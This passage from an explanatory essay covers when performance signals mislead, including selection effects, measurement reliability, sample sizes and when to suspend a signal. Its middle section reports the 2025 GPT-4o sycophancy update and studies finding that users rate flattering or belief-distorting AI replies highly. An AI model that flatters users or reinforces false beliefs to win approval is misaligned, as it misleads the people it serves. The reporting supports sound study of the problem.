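Suppose speed and accuracy are unrelated among applicants, and a firm hires those with the highest combined score. A slow applicant can get in only by being very accurate, and an inaccurate one only by being very fast. If both qualities follow normal distributions and count equally, their correlation among the people hired is

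(v − 1)/(v + 1),

where v is the variance of the combined score among those hired, divided by its variance among all applicants. If the firm hires the top half, v is 0.36 and the correlation is −0.47. If it hires the top tenth, v is 0.17 and the correlation is −0.71.

In this example, slower staff tend to be more accurate, but this doesn't imply that anyone would become more accurate by slowing down. An analyst who saw only the staff might still conclude that working faster makes people less accurate. The correlation does matter for dismissals, because a manager who fires the slowest staff will lose many of the most accurate ones.

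If the firm kept test results for rejected applicants, the analyst can check whether speed and accuracy were already negatively correlated before hiring. The analyst can also compare each worker's faster and slower weeks, allowing for the difficulty of the work, since hiring can't explain a difference within one person.

### User approval and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and reinforced their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the full release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the model, and they seemed to like it. Most of OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good.

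Some expert testers told OpenAI the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against favorable numbers, and it relied on the numbers. It completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such concerns even if user data look good.

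Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add that users in the trial were more likely to return to the new version daily. Neither approval nor return visits therefore revealed the new version's sycophancy. OpenAI restored the earlier version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged was also too sycophantic, so a before-and-after comparison would have understated the problem.

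OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

Larger records of user ratings show a similar conflict. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude and flagged those that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This held within every subject area, so differences between subjects, such as people rating relationship advice more generously than coding help, don't fully explain it.

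Users gave lower ratings when the conversation showed that they had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. But when they had apparently adopted a false belief, their ratings were above average. A user's rating is a poor test of accuracy if the user doesn't know that the answer was wrong.

These records are limited because users chose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones, so a fault in raw ratings doesn't necessarily carry over to a reward model.

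Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of the same model, for discussing policy or getting feedback on emails. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing back, the version instructed to put accuracy first answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions. People nevertheless rated the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. The instructions also changed its manner, so users may have disliked its tone rather than its accuracy. Making the model more sycophantic than usual didn't significantly raise its ratings, and the quality of the final emails was about the same with all four versions.

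### Unreliable measures and small samples

Random errors in either measure make a correlation look weaker than it is. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences instead of chance, and the correlation an analyst should expect to see is

true correlation × √(reliability of the signal × reliability of the target measure).

Suppose the true correlation between speed and accuracy among diligent raters is −0.3. If the speed score has a reliability of 0.8 and the accuracy measure, based on a few audited answers per rater, has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be about −0.19 (−0.3 × √(0.8 × 0.5)).

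This greatly increases the number of raters needed. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the number is approximately

n = [(1.96 + 0.842)/artanh(r)]² + 3,

where r is the correlation as it appears in the data and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent.

| Correlation in the data | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 85 |
| −0.2 | 194 |
| −0.19 | about 216 |
| −0.1 | 783 |

Few firms have 783 diligent raters doing the same job, but many can audit more answers from each rater. If errors are independent from one answer to the next, doubling the number of audited answers raises the accuracy measure's reliability from 0.5 to 0.67. The observed correlation is then −0.22, and the analyst needs about 162 raters instead of 216.

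Errors that affect both measures are more dangerous because they can create a correlation or hide one. If an analyst calculates agreement and accuracy from the same 20 answers, a rater who happens to be assigned easy questions will score high on both. This raises the correlation and can hide an inversion. Using different answers for each measure avoids the problem.

### When to suspend a signal

US health regulations separate the urgent decision to stop using a quality measure from the permanent decision about it. For outpatient surgery centers, CMS must remove a measure immediately if it believes that continued use raises patient safety concerns, then confirm the removal in the next round of rulemaking. For rural emergency hospitals, CMS must suspend such a measure and propose any permanent change later. Removing a measure for other reasons goes through the ordinary process, with time for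 public comment.

Other organizations could follow the same approach. Suspending a signal during an experiment makes sense if

qH > C,

where q is the probability that the signal is inverted, H is the harm an inverted signal would do during the experiment, and C is the cost of working without it. A strong suspicion isn't always necessary. If a two-week delay would cost a developer $100,000 and releasing a sycophantic model would do $2 million of harm, a 5% chance is enough to break even. The doubts of OpenAI's testers didn't prove that user approval was misleading, but they could have justified a short delay to measure sycophancy.

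An organization has good reason to stop using a signal for pay, promotion or training if better work repeatedly scores lower on the same items, or on items fairly adjusted for difficulty. A rule change that lowers quality in the affected group, but not in a similar unaffected one, is also strong evidence against the signal. For clot rates, the mechanism is obvious, the gap between hospitals is large, and the pattern persisted in clinical data. Ju and colleagues concluded that public reports and pay-for-performance programs should probably not use these rates.

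The antibiotic studies justified examining the measure more closely and making a simple fix, such as excluding uncertain diagnoses, more than abandoning it everywhere. A negative correlation among employees hired for speed and accuracy, or among workers who do different kinds of work, justifies only an experiment with matched pairs or planted work. If the signal still identifies careless workers, the organization can keep it for that purpose but stop using it to rank the diligent ones.
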